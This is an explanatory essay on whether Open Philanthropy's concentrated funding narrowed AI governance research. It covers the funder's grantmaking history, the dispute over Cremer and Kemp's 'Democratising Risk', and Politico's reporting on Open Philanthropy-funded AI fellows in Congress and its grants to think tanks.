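# Did concentrated philanthropic funding narrow AI governance research?

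## Who paid for AI governance research, and what the charge says

AI governance research is the study of the norms, laws, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers in universities, think tanks, charities and companies disagree about which problems matter most. From about 2016, Open Philanthropy, a funder in San Francisco, paid for much of the research on how to govern AI systems far more powerful than those that existed at the time. Some critics say its money narrowed the field, and others say the funder was too timid about politics. Its defenders answer that it built a field nobody else would pay for.

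Much of the dispute reflects a division between two sets of worries. The first is about catastrophic risk, the risk of harm on a global scale, and especially existential risk, the risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A researcher with these worries might ask whether tighter rules in the United States and Europe would make the world safer or push development towards states with lower safety standards. Another might ask which early signs would show that a dangerous capability is close, and how governments and companies should respond.

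The second set of worries is about harms from systems already in use. Who is responsible when software that screens job applicants discriminates? How much privacy can the law protect once machines can interpret camera footage, phone calls and shopping records? What should governments do for people whose work machines take over?

In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a scholarly chapter on the catastrophic-risk community and its donors, Campos and Schiff treat what are usually called AI safety and AI ethics as separate communities with separate roots. They also warn that this division is crude, since people in both may be concerned with privacy, manipulation, independent auditing and job losses.

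### How Open Philanthropy works

The money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and later the software company Asana, and his wife Cari Tuna, a former reporter who has led the couple's giving since 2011. Forbes India reports that most of it flows through their foundation, Good Ventures, and donor-advised funds. Good Ventures has said that it has no full-time staff and relies on the recommendations of two outside organisations, Open Philanthropy and the charity evaluator GiveWell. In 2023 it funded $575 million in grants that Open Philanthropy recommended, for causes from malaria to farm animal welfare.

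Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures and became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Its thinking draws heavily on effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Staff choose causes by their importance, tractability and neglectedness (how little attention others give them).

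Open Philanthropy's staff investigate and recommend grants, but the donors, Tuna and Moskovitz, have the final say. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger (2024), points out in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that Open Philanthropy is not itself a foundation and does not ultimately control the couple's money. In the earliest days, staff got approval by emailing Tuna. They later made many decisions on their own, but by early 2024 Tuna and Moskovitz were again more closely involved.

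The donors can refuse to fund work. In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of sub-causes, worth less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and said that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) gives the example of some conservative groups that might do useful AI policy work but might not suit Good Ventures. So a researcher with an unusual proposal could be turned down by either the staff or the couple who provided the money.

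For most of this period, Open Philanthropy listed its grants in a public database. A typical entry names the recipient, the sum and the purpose. One, for example, records $846,265 to the Vista Institute for AI Policy for operating costs and field-building, which means paying for fellowships, courses, institutes and careers to create a research field. The database made Open Philanthropy unusually easy to study, though it didn't include failed applications.

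In November 2025 the organisation changed its name to Coefficient Giving. For most of its history its employees had worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), and they now wanted to show that they advised many donors. Programmes became funds that other donors can join. Each fund now shows its own featured grants, which replaces the central database.

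Open Philanthropy's AI programme dates from 2015, when its staff wrote a short survey of the area, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They found very little funding for it. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had a budget of about $1 million in 2013, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute took in about $1.24 million in 2014. The one large gift was Elon Musk's $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit, for a round of research grants. About 300 applicants requested a total of about $100 million. Open Philanthropy also contributed money to the round.

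A year later Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, announced in the post *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI would be a major priority for 2016. He knew of no other private funder in the area on Musk's scale, and Musk had by then turned his attention to OpenAI. Campos and Schiff report that Open Philanthropy's grants for reducing AI risk totaled $330 million by 2023, a figure that includes technical safety research as well as governance.

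### What the funder said it wanted

The programme's central term was transformative AI. Karnofsky, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as future AI that brings about a transition comparable to or greater than the agricultural or industrial revolution. When he announced the priority, he put the chance of such AI within twenty years at 10% or more. He also distinguished between the dangers that someone might misuse the technology, that a powerful system might cause an accident by pursuing a badly specified goal, and that automation might worsen inequality and job prospects.

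Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy was "tentatively less likely" to work on inequality and jobs because such harm would probably develop gradually and leave time to respond, and because it was less extreme and somewhat less neglected. He added that this could easily change. His statement shows which research questions the funder planned to pay for, but not whether researchers outside its circle then studied anything different.

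The fullest account of Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants is Luke Muehlhauser's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, written around the end of 2020. He defined AI governance broadly, as the local and global norms, policies, laws, processes, politics and institutions (companies as well as governments) that affect what AI does to society. Within that field, Open Philanthropy concentrated on work that might improve the outcome of transformative AI, especially by making a catastrophe less likely. It did so because of longtermism, the view that the effects of present choices on the far future deserve great weight. On that view, a small chance of permanent disaster matters more than a certain but limited harm.

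Despite this priority, Muehlhauser said that much of the funded work would deal with immediate, tractable policy issues, and that grantees did not need to be interested in transformative AI. The staff did have to believe that the work would improve the odds of a good long-run outcome. In theory, even fairly simple software could count as transformative AI if the United States and Russia used it to automate parts of their nuclear command and it accidentally started a war.

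He described four kinds of work that Open Philanthropy funded. The first was research into how AI might develop and which policy goals would help, such as that of GovAI, a governance group at Oxford. The second was research and advocacy for goals the staff already favoured, chiefly better methods for gaining high assurance that an advanced system will behave as intended. The third was field-building, through scholarships and career advice. The fourth was training and advice for governments and companies, through bodies such as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University.

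Campaigns for particular laws are nearly absent from this account, and Muehlhauser explained why with an example. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 60% chance of doing nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit. Its expected value is 40 units, or one unit per $25,000. If the grant instead has a 40% chance of doing nothing, a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, and a 20% chance of producing 100 units of harm, its expected value falls to 20 units, or one per $50,000. Muehlhauser used the term "sign uncertainty" for not knowing whether reaching a goal would help or hurt. He had met it more often in AI governance than in some of the funder's other areas, and it was often reason enough to rule out a goal.

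In a footnote he listed 37 grants from 2015 to 2020 that Open Philanthropy had made at least partly for the sake of AI governance, with a rough guess at how much of each served that purpose. By his estimate, 22 of them went almost entirely to governance, and 14 of those 22 date from 2020, so the programme was still young when he described it. Many of the recipients were established institutions with no particular tie to effective altruism, including the RAND Corporation, Stanford University, the Wilson Center, the Center for a New American Security and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. These counts ignore the size of each grant, so they show the range of recipients but give little indication of where most of the money went.

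### Four claims and an opposite complaint

By 2023, when AI had become a matter for legislatures and summits, journalists were asking about the funder's reach, and some people suggested, as Berger acknowledged, that it had an "undue influence" on the debate. The complaint joins several claims, and any of them could be true while the rest are false:

1. Most of the money came from one source.
2. The money changed which questions researchers studied.
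3. It deterred researchers from criticising the funder or its ideas.
4. It served the interests of AI companies.

Open Philanthropy partly conceded the first point in 2025, when it wrote that it and Good Ventures were "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding". That describes gifts for AI safety, including technical work. Governments, universities and companies also pay for research on AI policy, and the funder's share shrinks as the definition of the field widens. A large share can also arise innocently, since a funder that looks for neglected causes will often become their main funder.

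A funder can supply a large share of a field's money without changing what researchers study. The second claim fails if the same people would have done the same work on someone else's money, so supporting it requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what researchers would have studied without the funder's grants. The claim can hold even if nobody changes their mind, because a field can also shift through a selection effect, in which some researchers get grants and stay while others get none and leave. Campos and Schiff write that the money let Open Philanthropy "express its strategic preferences and ideology through numerous channels", but they base this judgement on the history of the sector and don't compare research topics with and without the grants.

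The third claim is that there was a chilling effect, in which people censored themselves because they expected a penalty, whether or not one would follow. Berger replied to the charge of undue influence that Open Philanthropy's grantees and staff "disagree profoundly amongst themselves" about how likely the catastrophic risks are, what form they might take and how best to address them. This is some evidence against a party line, but less evidence that a grantee would feel safe saying the whole emphasis on catastrophe is a mistake. Karnofsky had listed a related reservation in 2016, that the funder's thinking might suffer from an "echo chamber" of close advisers and effective altruists.

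The fourth claim rests on financial and personal ties to AI companies. Good Ventures gave OpenAI's nonprofit $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, a rival AI company, in 2021, as Forbes India reports. Campos and Schiff argue that close relations with the companies may make it harder for the sector's main organisations to fund anything that industry leaders would see as too hostile. Concentrated funding is neither necessary nor sufficient for this problem.

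Other critics, many of them inside AI safety, make nearly the opposite complaint, that the funder held back political work. The early documents offer some support for this. In 2015 Open Philanthropy called it premature to advocate regulation, and a year later Karnofsky worried that people paid to talk about misuse would have reason to seek attention and so bring on bad rules. Muehlhauser's uncertainty about whether such work would help or harm was another reason for caution. Campos and Schiff observe that the catastrophic-risk side remained an elite and technical project, without the mass membership that gives the climate and animal welfare movements their leverage. This complaint is compatible with the main charge, because a funder can favour certain questions and, within them, favour research over campaigning.

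Claims about narrowing also need a starting point, because a field narrows only if it was once more varied. Scholars might drop their earlier subjects, for example, or institutes that once worked on labour and surveillance might turn to extinction. A funder may instead create a field that is narrow from the start, while work on the older subjects continues, perhaps undisturbed. Either process can produce a well-funded group of researchers who all ask about catastrophe. But narrowing should also lead to a decline, or at least a slowdown, in the work that the funder did not favour, while creation should bring in new people and new institutes.

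Some of the background suggests that the funding added new research rather than displacing other work. The main institutes working on catastrophic risk from AI held their views before Open Philanthropy had an AI programme. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had turned to the dangers of advanced AI by 2005, and Nick Bostrom of the Future of Humanity Institute published *Superintelligence*, the book that made those dangers widely known, in 2014. AI ethics drew on older traditions in engineering and computing ethics, and Campos and Schiff credit it with unusual success in getting its concerns into government policy documents. At the end of 2020 Open Philanthropy still thought that "relatively few people" in AI governance shared its focus, which would mean it was funding a minority within a larger field.

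Other facts suggest that a broader field was possible. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 call for proposals invited work on keeping control of AI systems alongside work on legal liability, privacy under surveillance and labour-market policy, all in one competition. Nothing in the subject required researchers to study these questions separately. The new field may also have drawn recruits away from existing research, even though no established scholar changed course and no existing institute lost a grant. A student who took a scholarship to study transformative AI might otherwise have studied policing software, or might have gone into banking.

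## The case that fear of losing funding discouraged criticism

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp were early-career researchers at two of the main centres for existential risk research, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. In December 2021 they published *Democratising Risk*, a long criticism of how their field worked. Cremer announced it on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, the movement's main discussion site, in a post titled *Democratising Risk—or How EA Deals with Critics* (2021). She wrote that senior colleagues had tried to stop the paper because they feared people would lose their grants over it. Those who replied included several grantmakers, people who had heard similar warnings, and people who doubted her account.

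The paper is about ideas and doesn't accuse any funder of punishing critics, whereas the post is about how people treated the authors. One commenter disagreed with most of the paper but still found the reported pressure troubling, and those two views are consistent.

### The ideas under attack

Cremer and Kemp argue that one outlook, which they call the "techno-utopian approach", has dominated the study of existential risk since the field began. It combines three beliefs. Transhumanists see value in going beyond present human biology, for instance through enhanced bodies or digital minds. Total utilitarians judge an act by the total well-being it produces, so they count creating extra happy people as a gain. Strong longtermists hold that, at least in some situations, people should do what they expect to be best for the very long run.

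Together these beliefs can make reducing extinction risk outweigh almost any other concern. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> future people if humanity never leaves Earth. With that estimate, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>−6</sup> = 10<sup>10</sup> (ten billion) expected lives, more than the number of people now alive. Estimates that include space settlement and simulated minds are many orders of magnitude larger.

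The outlook also affects what counts as a catastrophe. Nick Bostrom's influential definition treats a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible control over nature, as an existential catastrophe. So a nuclear war that kills everyone falls into the same category as a billion years of fair and sustainable life without much new technology. Cremer and Kemp think most people would reject this. They argue that it is risky for a field whose subject is everybody's future to rely on one such view, though they don't claim that an unpopular view must be false.

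Cremer and Kemp's main example from AI policy is Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. Ord considers AI the largest source of existential risk in the coming century, yet he recommends research on making advanced AI safe. Cremer and Kemp would also have considered moratoria, citizen surveys or transparency rules. They suspect his recommendation reflects a belief that powerful technology will arrive whatever anyone does. They also notice that researchers in the field seem more willing to stop dangerous biology than dangerous AI, and suggest that this is because AI, unlike risky virus experiments, is central to the techno-utopian future.

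A commenter on Cremer's post offered a different explanation, saying they knew many people in AI safety and biosecurity who would be delighted to learn that stopping was possible but doubted it because the economic incentives were so strong. The same commenter checked the paper's historical example, military weather modification, which Cremer and Kemp say a 1976 treaty seems to have curtailed. The source they cite also describes serious technical obstacles, so the treaty may deserve less credit. Another commenter said that proposals to stop or regulate AI were common in the community, and someone else asked whether any were public.

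Cremer and Kemp count citations to show that the outlook is dominant. By May 2021 two of Bostrom's papers, from 2002 and 2013, had 1,046 citations between them, while one of the few papers to offer a different framework had 24. The comparison is imperfect, as they acknowledge. The less-cited paper came out only in 2018, so it had less time to collect citations. They also point to well-known books such as *Superintelligence* and *The Precipice*. This is a reasonable case that the outlook was prominent, but it is little evidence about the effect of funding, since both of Bostrom's papers predate Open Philanthropy's AI programme.

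The paper's remarks on funding are brief. Cremer and Kemp report in a footnote that by December 2021 Open Philanthropy had given the Future of Humanity Institute more than $14 million and had made $196 million in grants for risks from AI, not all of them existential. They object that rich donors often also hold advisory positions. They also write that the techno-utopian worldview "appears to resonate with key funders", and cite Karnofsky's essays as an example. Funders and researchers could share this worldview because the funders chose researchers who held it or because the researchers persuaded the funders.

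### What Cremer says happened

The published text was version 28. According to Cremer, more than 20 people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen because they were likely to be sceptical. Many challenged the paper's arguments on their merits and improved it. Others said the authors lacked rigour or had bad intentions. Some said the criticism was misplaced because the community was already diverse and welcomed dissent, and that the techno-utopian approach didn't exist or didn't dominate.

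Cremer says that these last reviewers then tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending funders. Many were senior scholars. They said privately that criticizing central figures in effective altruism would make it impossible to get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy. She added, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted."

She thought the effect was harmful whether or not the fear was justified, and she was partly right, since even groundless fear can lead a researcher to drop a paper. But it matters whether the fear came from a funder's actions, colleagues' comments, or the researcher's own guess about the risk.

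Nobody in this case alleges that a funder threatened a critic. Proof of a threat would be something like an email, a witness to a conversation, or a refused grant with no other good explanation. In a later comment, Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had asked the worried scholars for their evidence and found their arguments unconvincing. She added that her own experience with people at Open Philanthropy suggested the opposite.

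A colleague's warning is easier to establish. It requires only credible testimony about what the colleague said, though the colleague may have sincerely believed the warning and been wrong. The testimony here comes from Cremer, who withheld names to protect people's privacy. A commenter named Lukas at first found the story hard to believe, because telling someone not to criticise central figures for fear of losing money sounded to him like a line for "cartoon villains". Another commenter, Joey, replied that he had heard it several times from different sources. After speaking to Cremer privately, Lukas said he was convinced that some people with a track record in the field had discouraged publication because of funding. He added that the case had particular features and that not every part of the movement was under the same pressure.

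This is decent evidence that the warnings happened, but it isn't fully independent, since Lukas relied on what Cremer told him and Joey described other occasions. Cremer's former adviser at the Future of Humanity Institute vouched for her sincerity, though he had no first-hand knowledge of her exchanges with reviewers. A sceptic who had suspected her of exaggerating to win sympathy then withdrew much of the suspicion.

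Self-censorship is the hardest of these to document, because the evidence is what people didn't write. Cremer reports that many effective altruists thanked her in private for a paper they wouldn't have dared to write, and that some who agreed with it asked her not to mention their names. An anonymous commenter claimed that speaking openly would end their career, and alleged "quasi-censorship" at several organisations. When others asked for evidence, the reply was that the relevant details would reveal the commenter's identity. That may well have been true, but it meant readers couldn't check the claims.

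These reports suggest that some people kept quiet about effective altruism and its leading ideas. They don't show that fear stopped any research on AI governance, because none of these people described a particular study they had abandoned.

### Why a warning could matter without a threat

Cremer says that some of the senior scholars had influence over junior researchers' funding and jobs, and that they acted on what they believed funders wanted. She thought Open Philanthropy might behave perfectly well while people lower in the hierarchy did harm by assuming that it wouldn't. In that case Open Philanthropy might never learn of the problem, because a junior researcher whose supervisor advised against a paper would have no application for it to reject.

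The people who gave such advice may have meant well. Lukas wondered whether some reviewers agreed with Cremer but were worried about her career. Another commenter suggested a different worry, that criticism of the movement's leading figures would put off its few rich supporters and leave everyone with less money. Both motives give a potential critic a reason to stay silent, though neither involves retaliation.

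There are other explanations for the hostility. Several readers thought the paper tried to cover too much. One complained that it asserted more often than it argued, and did not address obvious replies, such as the difficulty of giving future generations a vote. Cremer answered that a critique of a whole approach had to be broad, and that one reviewer had asked her and Kemp to narrow the paper but also to compare the approach with every alternative.

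Émile Torres, a former effective altruist who had become one of the movement's fiercest public critics, had worked with Kemp on an early draft of the paper. When this became known, a commenter called the failure to disclose it deceptive and asked whether Torres's involvement had contributed to the paper's reception. Cremer replied that she had joined in December 2020, that she and Kemp had parted from Torres because they wanted a different tone and content, and that the warnings concerned a completely different text. She said Torres came up in those conversations only as an example of the opportunities a critic can lose. If so, the reviewers weren't objecting to Torres as a co-author, but some may have drawn a lesson from how the movement had treated Torres.

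### The funders' answer

William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, was among the first to reply. He said he was sorry that people had discouraged the authors, offered to fund in-depth critical work on effective altruism or longtermism, and invited proposals by email. Another grantmaker promised that such criticism would not count against the authors or their institutes. A commenter writing for Open Philanthropy said that whoever had warned the authors "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds, which makes grants within the movement, also expressed interest in funding critiques.

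These replies to Cremer's post gave critics some protection, because they were public and specific, and a critic who later lost a grant could have quoted them. But they came after publication, too late to help anyone who had already given up on a paper. They also left funders free to turn down criticism they considered poor, as any research funder must be.

Commenters argued at length about that freedom. One, called Rubi, wrote that it was a bad sign if criticism of the dominant view cost people money, but "completely valid" if poor criticism did. Rubi also argued that funders had a responsibility to limit the reach of wrong arguments that would do harm. Others objected strongly to this last idea, and one said that it was hard to separate judging the quality of research from disagreeing with its conclusions. Some reviewers had just told Cremer and Kemp that their work lacked rigour. Authors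 in that position may not be reassured to hear that good criticism is safe, because they can't know beforehand whether a funder will consider theirs good.

Michael Plant, a happiness researcher who had long urged effective altruists to take mental health more seriously, described a similar uncertainty. He wrote in the discussion of Cremer's post that he had raised the subject with GiveWell about once a year since 2015 and had come to think its staff regarded him as a crank. GiveWell began to engage seriously only in 2021. An Open Philanthropy employee replied that he had looked into the field in 2015 and found the research weak, so in his case the lack of funding reflected disagreement on the substance. Plant would have liked to hear those reasons at the time. His complaint was about neglect rather than punishment and did not involve AI, but he could not tell from the outside whether his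 ideas had been considered and rejected or simply ignored.

Aaron Gertler gave the most detailed defence. He disclosed that he had spent three years at the Centre for Effective Altruism and was about to start work at Open Philanthropy. He found it inconceivable that the Future of Humanity Institute, with dozens of researchers and a steady flow of grants, would lose money over one paper. Kemp's institute in Cambridge didn't appear in Open Philanthropy's grants database, so there was no grant to cut. Open Philanthropy had also funded dozens of AI organisations, and Gertler thought at least one of their scholars had probably contradicted its views. He had looked for a clear case of retaliation but never found one.

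Gertler's argument is strong as it applies to institutes, because a funder would gain little by punishing a whole institute for one author's opinions and would risk a scandal. But a junior researcher's next contract can be at risk even when the institute's budget is safe. The absence of grants to Cambridge also doesn't entirely remove the worry, because Cremer had described a fear about *potential* funders. Gertler said he had no idea whether differences of outlook explained that absence.

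Another commenter's experience supported the funders' side. While working at an organisation funded by Open Philanthropy, this person had published several critiques of research by other organisations it funded, and had concluded that it was safe to make good arguments. The commenter allowed that existential risk might be different. It might be, because pointing out an error in another grantee's research challenges a funder less than saying that the funder's whole worldview is unrepresentative.

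Besides assurances, Cremer wanted the movement to break up its big funding bodies, protect whistle-blowers, pay for critical work and give ordinary members some control over grants. Commenters pointed out that only the donors could break up their foundations, and that they had little reason to hand their money to people who didn't share their aims. People also disagreed about how much splitting them up would help. One person argued that if the funders agreed too closely, a researcher would be in much the same position as with one funder. Another replied that even funders with similar goals would be less likely to all reject someone who had upset a particular individual.

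### After publication

Cremer later wrote that people in the movement had "so far been kind towards me" and that awareness of self-censorship had grown. She hoped her experience would encourage others. Her account is evidence against the gloomiest predictions, at least in her case. But one commenter had already warned that the paper's appearance did not prove that nobody was being silenced, since readers never see the papers that authors abandon.

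The Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024. It attributed the closure to years of administrative trouble with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which it belonged, and not to the loss of a funder, so the closure doesn't support the fear that critics would lose funding. Continued grants to an institute wouldn't refute that fear either, because they show little about what happens to individual critics.

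In 2022 effective altruists held a contest with prizes for criticism of the movement. This fits the funders' claim that they wanted to hear from critics, and it gave people a reason to write things they might otherwise have kept to themselves. But the warnings Cremer described were about future grants and jobs, which could reasonably have mattered more than a single prize to someone who expected to need a new contract every two years.

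Open criticism continued, and Cremer published an article about the movement in Vox in 2023. Yet "Doing EA Better", a widely read critique, appeared anonymously on the Forum in January of that year, a year after the grantmakers had given their assurances. By February, Forum users were arguing about why critics used pseudonyms and whether there were too many throwaway accounts. Anonymity is weak evidence that critics feared funders in particular, because a writer may be hiding from an employer, friends or strangers online.

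One commenter on Cremer's post proposed an anonymous survey of academics in the movement to find out whether they all thought something they were too scared to say. Adding questions about which papers they had abandoned and whose reaction they feared could have helped distinguish fear of Open Philanthropy from fear of colleagues.

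## The case that the money pushed policy research away from present harms

In 2023, people who studied discrimination, surveillance and working conditions raised a different complaint. They were less concerned with whether researchers felt free to criticise a funder than with the effect of the funder's money in Washington, where Congress had begun seriously considering AI laws.

Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon published an investigation of that money in October 2023. The critics in it included Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. They argued that policymakers have limited attention, and that experts paid by Open Philanthropy were drawing it toward speculative dangers and away from bias, privacy, misinformation and copyright.

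### Why present harms should come first

Janet Haven, who runs the research institute Data & Society, presented a fuller version of this case to a group of senators that December. In *Written Statement of Janet Haven* (2023), she cited evidence that AI was already contributing to racial bias in medical treatment, arbitrary decisions about benefits, and civil-rights abuses by the police. An article in *Scientific American* listed similar harms, including wage theft by software that manages workers.

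Haven objected that nobody can disprove a prediction of doomsday. She wrote that politicians who tried to prevent nuclear war had clear evidence of what nuclear weapons do to people and cities, and that nothing equivalent existed for AI. She accepted that lawmakers should consider the possibility, but not that it deserved most of their time.

She also thought that laws against present harms would protect people from future ones. Suppose Congress required companies to test a system before release, report on its effects, and withdraw it if it proved unsafe. Those rules would help patients who had been wrongly denied care by a program, as well as regulators trying to spot a model that could design a poison. If so, Congress loses little by starting with present harms.

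This second argument is stronger than the first, which Haven's own poison example weakens. Researchers had tested whether generative AI could create new poisons, so at least some warnings about future systems can be checked against evidence. But if the same rules address both catastrophe and present harms, an expert who asks for testing out of fear of catastrophe isn't necessarily taking anything away from people harmed today. A testing rule that covers only the largest models, however, would do nothing about a simple program that screens job applicants.

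In 2016 Karnofsky held nearly the opposite view, that slower harms such as job losses could wait. He and Haven disagreed about which mistake would be harder to correct, and they would have disagreed even if Open Philanthropy had never made a grant.

Some critics wanted only a different balance of attention. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously but rejects a sole focus on artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work). The group complains that artificial general intelligence gets "outsized attention" while highly capable models already need urgent governance.

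### Was Congress distracted?

The complaint about attention is partly a factual claim about what Congress discussed. Sarah Myers West is managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. The institute's *Big Tech Moves Fast. DC Doesn't* reproduces her warning that fear-mongering about future harms can draw attention away from what governments could do immediately. At that point, the institute had not taken part in the talks that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was holding on AI legislation.

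Schumer's group later held nine forums in the autumn of 2023. According to the Senate AI Working Group, one covered safeguarding against AI risks and another national security. Others covered the workforce, high-impact uses of AI, elections and democracy, privacy and liability, and transparency and copyright. Several of the subjects that critics feared would be neglected therefore had their own forums. Haven and Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, both spoke at the forum on risk, which had "doomsday scenarios" in its title. Omaar's *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* urged policymakers to stay clear-eyed about grandiose and uncertain claims.

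The list of topics is hard to reconcile with the idea that catastrophe had pushed everything else off the agenda, though it doesn't show how senators divided their attention afterwards or what their staff worked on between meetings. That October, civil-society groups coordinated by the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2023) wrote to Congress to ask for more attention to harms already under way, and even they welcomed legislators' interest.

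The AI companies may have influenced the policy debate more than any foundation did. The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation* counts 13 technology chief executives among the 22 reported guests at the first forum. Tech Policy Press' *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future* suggests why executives might like to talk about distant dangers. Sam Altman of OpenAI signed a public warning about extinction, but he also suggested that his company might leave Europe because of a law concerned with copyright, privacy and policing.

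### The fellows in Congress

Bordelon found that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks (summarised in Lazzaro, 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, Fortune). The three senators leading the work on AI with Schumer (Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young) each had one of these fellows. Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing a licensing system for AI, had another, who had come straight from OpenAI. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay for such placements.

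The fellowships came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people with technical knowledge and places them in one- or two-year posts. Bordelon reported that the grant behind them was nearly $3 million. Open Philanthropy lists it as $2,869,940, awarded in January 2022 for the first cohort of what was then its own Technology Policy Fellowship. The money went to the fellows, their hosts and the running of the programme. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, a spokesman told Politico that Horizon's founders first worked as consultants to Open Philanthropy, until they could set up a legal entity and pay fellows themselves.

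That first cohort had 15 members, at an average of about $191,000 each. Two went to Congress and three to federal departments or agencies. The other ten went to think tanks and nonprofits, including the Brookings Institution and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Those ten matter more than the two in Congress for judging whether the money changed research, although the congressional fellows attracted most of the publicity.

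Open Philanthropy replied to Bordelon that it also supports people who don't share its concerns about catastrophic risk. The 2022 list partly supports this, since one of the 15 placements was at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group that works on many of the subjects Raji and Venkatasubramanian thought neglected. That is a small share, though, and most of the other hosts worked on security, health or foreign policy.

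Horizon responded that it doesn't screen fellows for their beliefs. It told the Washington Examiner, a conservative publication, that its fellows "span the ideological spectrum" and that their hosts decide what they work on. An unnamed person close to Horizon told the same reporter that some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against burdensome regulation.

Horizon's fellowship programme can favour one set of concerns even if it never asks applicants what they believe. The 2022 grant was for placements in AI or biosecurity policy, and Open Philanthropy filed it under its work on pandemics and on risks from advanced AI. People who care about those subjects are more likely to apply. An equally well-funded programme on housing discrimination or police surveillance would have sent different people to the same offices.

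The effects may also outlast the fellowships. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, puts the share of graduates who stayed in policy or public service at 100%. The Washington Examiner treats the job offers that fellows receive as a sign of lasting influence, while Founders Pledge treats the same pattern as a reason to give. Both could be right, because a funder that pays for useful training also gets some say over which skills a government acquires.

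### The think tanks

Much larger sums went to research organisations. Open Philanthropy helped launch Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in 2019 with a grant of $55 million over five years. It then added $8 million and later another $42 million (The Hoya, *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*), for a total of $105 million. The Hewlett Foundation gave CSET $2 million in 2019 and $3 million in 2022, together less than a twentieth of what Open Philanthropy gave.

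CSET and the RAND Corporation, another large recipient, both answered Bordelon by pointing to their editorial independence. Dewey Murdick, CSET's director, had earlier told The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, that the money had given the centre more freedom to find the problems most relevant to Washington. Tessa Baker, its director of operations, told the newspaper that Open Philanthropy could trust CSET to pursue the mission set out in the grant agreement. These accounts are compatible, because a centre can choose every report it writes after agreeing to a broad mission with its funder.

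In this case the agreed subject was national security. The 2019 grant page includes a concern that American policymakers focused too much on technological superiority and too little on accidents or arms races. CSET's early output of more than 120 reports in about three years included work on military AI, robotics patents and machine learning with small data sets. This work was neither speculation about human extinction, which counts against part of the critics' charge, nor research on bias or privacy.

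Displacement also seems unlikely here given the founding staff's backgrounds. They included a former China analyst at the Central Intelligence Agency, a former data scientist at the Department of Homeland Security, and scholars of cybersecurity. Without the grant, they would probably have continued in security work. Little in their careers suggests they would have studied software that screens job applicants. Hiring them may have made security a larger part of AI policy research, but it didn't take them away from studying present harms.

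RAND is an older and much bigger institution. The gifts to it were unusual because its president, Jason Matheny, could spend them as he saw fit. Bordelon reported two, of $5.5 million and $10 million. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* confirms the first, which Matheny used for a policy training programme and a research fund. The second appears to be a biosecurity gift that Open Philanthropy now lists at $14 million. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a further gift of $10.5 million in the month of the investigation.

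A gift spent at the president's discretion gives the funder little formal control over individual studies. But Open Philanthropy knew Matheny well. He had founded CSET, and the 2019 grant page described him as unusually attentive to risks from new technologies and as sharing the funder's interest in cost-effective ways of doing good. A funder that chooses a leader with similar priorities has less need to give instructions. Matheny may also have held those priorities independently, and the gifts to RAND alone can't show whether he would have started similar programmes with other money.

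Open Philanthropy warned in 2019 that it would need to reconsider its support for CSET if Matheny left. It continued to fund the centre under a new director, Murdick, with a $42 million grant.

Bordelon also reported about $5.2 million for the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that published the 2023 warning about extinction. It received less than RAND or CSET, the other two research organisations, but its funding best fits the description of money spent on speculative dangers. The combined total for all three is large, but it also covers pandemic preparedness and defence analysis.

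### From influence to research questions

Bordelon documented payments and placements, which may be enough to raise worries about a conflict of interest. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight is worried because he thinks it is improper for a group with an interest in AI policy to pay people who may help write it, whatever those people believe.

The investigation isn't evidence that any researcher changed a research question. An example of such evidence would be a scholar who had planned to study facial recognition but switched to biological weapons after receiving a grant. The effect could plausibly be less direct. Congressional staff ask think tanks for briefings, so if more staff worry about advanced AI, think tanks have a reason to write about it, including those that Open Philanthropy never funded. This could be studied by comparing what committees requested before and after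 a fellow arrived, but the investigation included no such comparison.

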